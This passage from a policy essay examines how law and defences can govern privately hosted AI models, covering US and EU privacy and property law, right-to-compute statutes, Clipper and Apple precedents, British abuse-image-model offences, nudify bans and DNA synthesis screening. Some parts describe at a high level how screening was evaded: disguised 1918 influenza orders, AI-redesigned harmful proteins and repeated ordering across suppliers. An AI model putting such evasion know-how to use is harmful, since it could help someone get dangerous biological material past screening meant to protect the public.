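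The June directive against Anthropic made these questions more urgent. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who wanted lawyers to look for cases that could establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

### May the police look for inference inside a home?

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and three rulings suggest how it would apply to a search for AI hardware.

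In 1992, federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in his Oregon home pointed a thermal camera at it from the street. Part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm, which was consistent with grow lamps. The agents used the scan to help get a warrant and found more than 100 plants. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that the scan was itself a search and needed a warrant, because the agents had used a device that wasn't in general public use to learn about the inside of a home.

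A server with eight B300s in a garage gives off as much heat as ten electric heaters, so it might well show up on a thermal camera. The police would need a warrant to scan the garage with one. This protection may weaken now that people can buy thermal cameras for their phones. Businesses have less protection than homes, so a server in an office is easier to investigate.

The second ruling concerns Naperville, an Illinois city with its own power utility, which installed meters that recorded each home's electricity consumption every 15 minutes. Residents sued, and in 2018 an appeals court agreed that collecting the readings was a search, because the readings can show when people are home and which appliances they use. But the judges found the search reasonable, since the city wanted the data to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. They warned that they might decide differently if the city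 took readings more often or made them easily available to the police.

Searching the same readings for signs of AI would be the kind of change the judges had in mind. It would also produce poor evidence, because a gaming card at full load adds about 0.14 kilowatt-hours to a 15-minute reading, as does a small heater.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) is about records that companies hold. Under older rulings, people had little protection for information they gave to a bank or phone company. Relying on those rulings, the FBI got 127 days of location records for the phone of Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled that the FBI needed a warrant because the records showed his movements in great detail and carrying a phone is practically unavoidable. The Court called its ruling narrow and did not extend it to ordinary business records.

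Applied to self-hosted inference, the rulings suggest roughly this:

| What investigators want | Closest precedent | Do they need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat scan of a house | *Kyllo* | yes |
| Detailed power readings from a home | *Naperville* | probably, if they want them as evidence |
| Cloud customer's name, payments and rental hours | older rulings on bank records | probably not |
| Stored prompts and answers | rulings on email, and perhaps *Carpenter* | probably |

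Customer checks by cloud companies would be fairly safe from a constitutional challenge. American hotels, for example, have long kept guest registers. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that police can't demand a hotel's register without first giving the hotel a chance to have the demand reviewed. A database of cloud customers that officials could search at any time might fail for the same reason.

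The best reply to the privacy objection is that police can get warrants. If they trace an attack to a particular house, they can take their evidence to a judge and then seize the computer. The Fourth Amendment mainly prevents them from checking every house in the hope of finding something, which would waste effort anyway, because so little about a home machine is visible from outside.

That reply is less convincing for chips that report on their owners. A chip that reported to the authorities which model it was running would reveal far more than a smart meter does, and would do so for millions of people who are not suspected of anything. The flexHEG design would avoid most of this problem because it applies its rules locally.

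### The European position

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, the home and communications in Article 7, personal data in Article 8, and the freedom to receive and share information in Article 11. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. European judges would therefore probably spend less time than American ones on whether weights are speech, and more on whether a restriction goes too far.

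European court rulings on telecoms data are the closest guide. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic and location data for at least six months. Later rulings allowed governments to make companies keep everyone's IP addresses under certain conditions, and other data for a limited time during a serious threat to national security. By analogy, the EU could probably require cloud companies to identify people who rent AI servers, but a duty to store everyone's prompts in case the police want them later would probably be disproportionate.

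### Property in one's own machine

Owners' strongest case is against a control that disables a machine they have already bought. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, in a case about raisins, that this includes movable goods. But a rule that only limits how people use their property rarely counts as taking it. In 1979 the court refused compensation to traders who could no longer sell artefacts made with eagle feathers, since they could still keep and display the artefacts.

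A ban on running one model would leave the owner of an RTX 5090 free to use the card for everything else. If the government permanently shut down a server, its owner would lose well over half a million dollars and have a much better claim.

Money can settle this objection but not the others. If private owners of small clusters held 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of an assumed 20 million worldwide, buying them all at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would cost nearly $19 billion, which a large government could afford. The Charter is even more permissive about limits on use, because Article 17 lets laws regulate how people use their possessions where the general interest requires it.

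### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states want to protect computer owners more strongly than these general rules do. Montana's governor signed a right to compute into law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* calls it the world's first.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The term includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it almost certainly covers a downloaded model.

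The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. An earlier draft by the Montana Legislature recognised only interests in public health or safety, so the final version gives the government more grounds for restricting computation. The bill also originally required shutdown capabilities for critical infrastructure that AI controls, but the Act requires only a risk management policy.

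Montana could probably still ban the use of a model that gave real help with biological weapons, if it could show that punishing misuse wouldn't be enough. A general requirement to register gaming PCs would be much harder to justify.

The Act binds state and local government but does not override federal law, so it has no effect on export controls or a federal chip mandate. It doesn't stop Nvidia from restricting its own cards. A later legislature can repeal it or make exceptions. And because it protects only "lawful purposes", the state could argue that a use it has banned is no longer lawful, which would leave very little of the right if courts agreed.

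New Hampshire and Ohio also considered similar laws in 2026. The New Hampshire bill would have set much the same test, and the industry group NetChoice supported it. NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) argues that the rights to speak and own property now depend on the right to use technology. The bill reached the Senate but ended in "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). In Ohio, a House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August.

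### The Clipper chip and Apple's photo scanning

Protest has stopped controls on people's devices before any court had to rule on them. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the police listen in. Each chip had its own key. Two government agencies would each keep half of a copy of that key and hand it over for a lawful wiretap.

Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected that people would have to trust the agencies, and that foreign customers wouldn't buy phones the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the police from finding the key to a call. Each call carried a block of data that the police needed to find the right key, and the receiving chip checked that block with a 16-bit checksum. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, which takes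 about 65,536 attempts. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the plan was effectively abandoned by 1996.

Apple's plan was closer to the blocklists that some people imagine for AI chips. In August 2021 the company announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple's staff would review an account after about 30 matches. More than 90 organisations asked Apple to drop the plan, largely because a government could order it to add other images to the list. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September and abandoned it in December 2022.

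Clipper and Apple's scanning plan were easier to stop than a law would be, since Clipper was voluntary and Apple worried about its customers. Dropping them also had a downside. In 2023 Apple reported 267 cases of suspected child abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports, while Google, which scans files on its own servers, reported about 1.5 million. The companies' different services explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that Apple's customers had so little of this material.

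A chip that checked model weights against an official list would face the same objection as Apple's plan, because a list that starts with a few dangerous models could later include models that merely embarrass the government.

### Who gains power from the controls?

The market for advanced AI already favours a few companies. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because training a model costs a lot and serving another customer costs little. If the government stopped people from running open models, customers would lose their main alternative to those companies.

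Computing power is just as concentrated among countries. Gomes cites figures showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, of which 30 offer GPUs, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. Most countries can't train a leading model but can run and adapt one that somebody else has published. Gomes expects restrictions to make those countries more dependent on foreign providers and push some users towards unsupervised channels.

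Governments could misuse the controls too. Londono (2026) warns in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. With a closed model, officials only need to pressure one company. If they also controlled an allowlist on every chip, they could disable the software of a newspaper or an opposition party. Activists have good reason to want tools that their government can't switch off, though Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* exaggerates when it calls open-weight models the one thing that lets them fight authoritarianism.

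The best reply is that a lack of controls can also concentrate power. A police state can download an open model and use it to read its citizens' messages, and there is no provider who could refuse to serve it. A company or government with 100,000 chips can do far more with the same model than a citizen with one, so limits on large clusters could protect ordinary people from those who already have the most power.

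Sastry and colleagues favour compute governance but take the danger seriously. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, protecting privacy, reviewing the controls regularly and providing procedural safeguards. They also expect more evasion where controls severely affect people's privacy or access to chips. Gomes would put hardware controls under an international institution loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This would prevent any one country from deciding alone, but citizens would find it hard to vote the institution out.

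### How governments regulate other dangerous goods

People accept many limits on dangerous things they own. In Britain, police normally visit an applicant's home to check gun storage before granting a firearms certificate. The United States requires gun dealers to run background checks even though its constitution protects gun ownership.

Chemicals are a closer comparison because most buyers want them for harmless reasons. People can use concentrated hydrogen peroxide to make explosives, so since 2021 the EU has banned sales to the public of solutions above 12%. Member countries may license buyers for concentrations up to 35%. Sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Hair bleach is weaker than the limit, so the rule hardly affects ordinary shoppers.

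Americans who buy cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, have had to show identification and sign a logbook since 2006. Police found far fewer home methamphetamine laboratories at first, but producers in Mexico supplied much of the drug instead.

These rules work best where a threshold separates dangerous purchases from ordinary ones. A threshold for AI servers could do this reasonably well, since few private individuals buy eight B300s. Sellers would have to identify buyers and report suspicious orders, which is little more than governments already require of pharmacies and chemical suppliers. No such threshold exists for gaming cards, because people buy the same card for games and for AI. Chemicals also get used up, unlike a copy of a model.

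## What can law and defence do if the computation stays private?

Law can punish people for what they do with a private model, and in a few cases for having the model at all. Defences such as software updates and DNA screening can also block an attack even if no one knows which model, if any, the attacker used to plan it. Neither does much about harm that stays on the attacker's own computer.

### When having the file is the crime

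Britain has created an offence that covers a model on a home computer. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", a thing made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children or to help create them. The maximum sentence is five years. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which covers a model's weights and adapter files.

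Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it was illegal in Britain to make, possess or share child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but not to possess a model built to generate them. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

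Police can enforce the offence without anyone monitoring what people run. They usually reach a suspect's computer through something such as a payment, a tip or an undercover conversation. Hugh Nelson came to police attention after he offered his services to an undercover officer in a chatroom. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced him to 18 years for crimes that included making and selling AI-assisted abuse images. Under the new offence, police who search a computer and find only the model will still be able to bring a charge.

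The Act also lets border officers make a traveller unlock a device if the officers reasonably suspect it holds abuse images. A scan compares the device's files with a police database of known images in about 15 seconds. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% yielded useful intelligence. But the factsheet doesn't say how officers chose the travellers, and the scan can't find an image someone has just generated at home, because that image isn't in the database yet.

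In late August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marked section 72 as not yet in force. Nobody could have been prosecuted under it by then, and there is no evidence yet of whether it deters anyone.

### Why a general model is harder to ban this way

The British offence works because a model trained to produce child abuse images has almost no lawful use. The file is strong evidence of its maker's intent, and few innocent people will have a copy. The Act protects people who received a copy unasked and did not keep it for long, and people who had no reason to suspect what it was. It also lets ministers authorise organisations to test whether models can produce such images.

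None of this applies to Kimi K3 or a general 30-billion-parameter model, even after someone has removed its safety training. A ban on possessing the altered model would cover a thief who uses it to write malware, a company that uses it to test its own network and a novelist who uses it to help with a violent scene.

English law handles other general tools by looking at the person's purpose. Section 6 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess an article, including a program or data, for use in fraud. The maximum sentence is five years. A language model could count if its owner also had fake bank letters and a list of victims, but the same file would be legal for someone who didn't intend to use it for fraud. This approach is fairer than banning the model, but prosecutors need more evidence than the file, and they may get it only after someone has lost money.

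### Bans on "nudify" apps

Governments have also targeted businesses that turn image models into easy-to-use products. Nudify apps take an ordinary photo of someone and generate a fake nude. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, anyone who makes or supplies such a tool can get up to three years in prison. A defendant who took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use has a defence. Possession is not an offence under this section. Websites that store other people's files are not liable if they didn't know what a file was and remove it promptly once they find out, which gives model-sharing sites a reason to act on complaints.

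The EU's ban on these systems began on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online that afternoon, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, including more than six million from the EU. The only site that seemed to have closed was under Estonian law. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the apps from spreading.

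One day is too short to judge a ban. Green members of the European Parliament, who want tougher enforcement, also commissioned the research. A site could stay online legally if it had added proper safeguards, though Mantzarlis (2026) notes in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that outsiders can't check them.

The ban covers more than apps built to undress people. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, providers may not sell a system that can make these images unless it has adequate technical safeguards. How this applies to open weights is unclear, since users can remove a model's safeguards. Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the Act's open-source exemption doesn't apply to banned systems, so someone who fine-tunes an open image model to undress people and offers the result can break the law. He doubts that the ban covers sharing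 the weights alone. He also thinks the ban binds private users, though the Act exempts personal use.

### Takedowns and liability

Once someone posts an image, platforms can remove it without knowing what made it. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that new rules in the United States and Britain require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight women were online at the time. The other cases included pages that advertised nudify tools next to a politician's portrait.

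Shultz and colleagues criticise EU law for acting only after the harm and for leaving victims to find and report the images. The law's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of this material is on small sites, often based abroad. The researchers want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. This can work, as it did when Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known site for such videos, closed in May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. But someone with an image model on a gaming PC needs none of these companies until they want to share or sell the result.

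Product liability gives firms that package open models a reason to make them safer. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for defective software without proving negligence. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds this software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. If a health app based on a downloaded model told a patient to take ten times the right dose, the patient could sue the app's maker.

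The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it would not compensate someone who lost only money. It would also do little for the victim of a criminal who runs a model privately, because the model did what its user wanted and there may be no company to sue.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who uses a self-hosted model to plan a biological attack still needs physical materials. One way to get a virus is to order pieces of its DNA from a company that makes them, and many of these companies check what customers order.

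For the check, software compares each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews close matches. The company also verifies the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. A university laboratory that studies influenza may receive material that the company should refuse to sell to an unknown buyer with a home address. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to screen both sequences and customers. The group estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

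In most countries, screening synthetic DNA orders is voluntary. A 2024 American framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it didn't bind private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025.

Tests have exposed serious gaps in how suppliers screen orders. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused one of the deadliest pandemics in history. Thirty-six of the suppliers shipped them.

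Even good screening can fail if a buyer may keep trying. If each supplier independently stops 95% of dangerous orders, the chance that at least one of ten ships the order is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Suppliers could reduce this a lot by telling each other about refused orders. The repeated attempts would also create evidence, since the buyer could expect nine or ten refusals, and any supplier that refused might call the police.

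AI can also help people get past screening software. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft reported using freely available protein-design models to produce over 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. Screening programs missed many of these at first, but after an update they caught an average of 97% of those most likely to still work. This is one of the clearest measured effects of any defence against self-hosted AI, though nobody made the proteins to check which ones were dangerous.

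Screening DNA suppliers' orders misses the DNA that some laboratories make on their own benchtop machines. It also misses pathogens that people take from nature or steal. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 contained bacteria grown from a laboratory stock, so no DNA company would have seen an order. Chemical weapons and explosives need separate controls.

### Giving defenders a head start

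Cyberattacks have no similar physical step, so the best protection is to fix software before attackers can exploit it. A developer can help by giving its model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

How much this helps depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Suppose attackers get a comparable model after G months, defenders need F months to find and fix a flaw, and half of the remaining machines install the fix every h months. The share still exposed when the attackers catch up is

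2^(−(G − F) ÷ h)

If defenders have a five-month lead, take one month to prepare a fix, and the number of unpatched machines then halves every month, about 6% of machines are still exposed when the lead ends. If the number halves every six months, as it might for hospital equipment, 63% are still exposed. On these assumptions, the eleven days between Kimi K3's announcement and its release would have been too short to prepare a single fix, even if Moonshot had given defenders access on the first day.

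There is good evidence that AI can help defenders. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that organisers had planted in widely used software and correctly fixed 68%. Today's models are much better. But the difference between the two figures favours attackers, because they only need to find a flaw. A published fix also shows them where to look on machines that haven't installed it.

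The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows the harm slow updates can cause. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, but the attack still disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

A developer that gives defenders early access also has to decide who counts as a defender. Large companies are easy to identify, but much of the world's software depends on small projects run by volunteers. Publishing the model lets those volunteers run it on their own code, but attackers get it on the same day.

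### Adapting to models that everyone has

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues made the broader case for defence in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. Society can make harmful use less likely, prevent such use from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. They recommend that governments and companies repeatedly identify new risks, choose responses and carry them out.

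The threat of prison is meant to deter fraudsters who use private models. Login keys, small devices that work only with the genuine website, can make a stolen password useless. They work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the phishing email. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring these keys in early 2017.

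Refunds limit victims' losses after a fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. The rule wouldn't have helped Arup, because it doesn't cover large companies.

Later writers have mostly developed the argument without measuring its effects. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that governments should use the "adaptation buffer" between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread to prepare. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They favour resilience over attempts to keep AI from spreading, partly because such attempts concentrate power. Their argument is persuasive for phishing and ordinary hacking, where defences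 already work, but weaker for a pandemic, where Amodei's point about slow vaccines applies.

| Lever | What it does | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Offence of possessing an abuse-image model | deters and punishes, and lets police act on the file alone | general models, and owners nobody investigates |
| Nudify bans | deter and punish suppliers, and block some sites | private use, and sites abroad |
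| Takedown duties | limit the spread of an image | images nobody shares or reports |
| Product liability | deters careless companies and compensates people they injure | deliberate misuse by a private user |
| DNA screening | blocks some orders and detects suspicious buyers | natural or stolen pathogens, and home synthesis |
| Early access and patching | blocks attacks on updated systems | machines that nobody updates |
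| Login keys and bank refunds | block account theft and repay victims | other kinds of fraud, and large companies |

### What if punishment comes too late?

The main objection to relying on criminal law is that it acts after the harm. A penalty deters someone only if

chance of being caught × cost of the penalty > expected gain

and this fails for an attacker who expects to die or believes that nobody will trace the attack. Compensation also has a ceiling, because a company can't pay more than it owns. No court could make up for a pandemic.

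Criminal law can sometimes apply before any harm is done. Conspiracy and attempt are crimes in themselves, and in the United States, possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon carries a sentence of up to life in prison. But police still have to discover the plan, and one person working with a private model leaves few traces.

For the worst harms, then, checks that block an attack matter more than punishing the attacker afterwards. Unlike controls on models, these checks also catch people who never used AI, so they would be worth paying for even if no one had ever published a model's weights. For example, a DNA supplier that refuses an order for a dangerous virus protects the public whether the buyer got the idea from Kimi K3, a textbook or a colleague.

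Several imperfect checks can also add up. If an attacker had to get past three independent ones, each of which stopped 70% of attempts, only

0.3^3 ≈ 2.7%

would succeed. Real checks are less independent than that, since someone skilled enough to evade one is more likely to evade the others. And 2.7% is a good result for phishing emails but a frightening one for attempts to start a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues accordingly present adaptation as a complement to controls on which models developers build and release.
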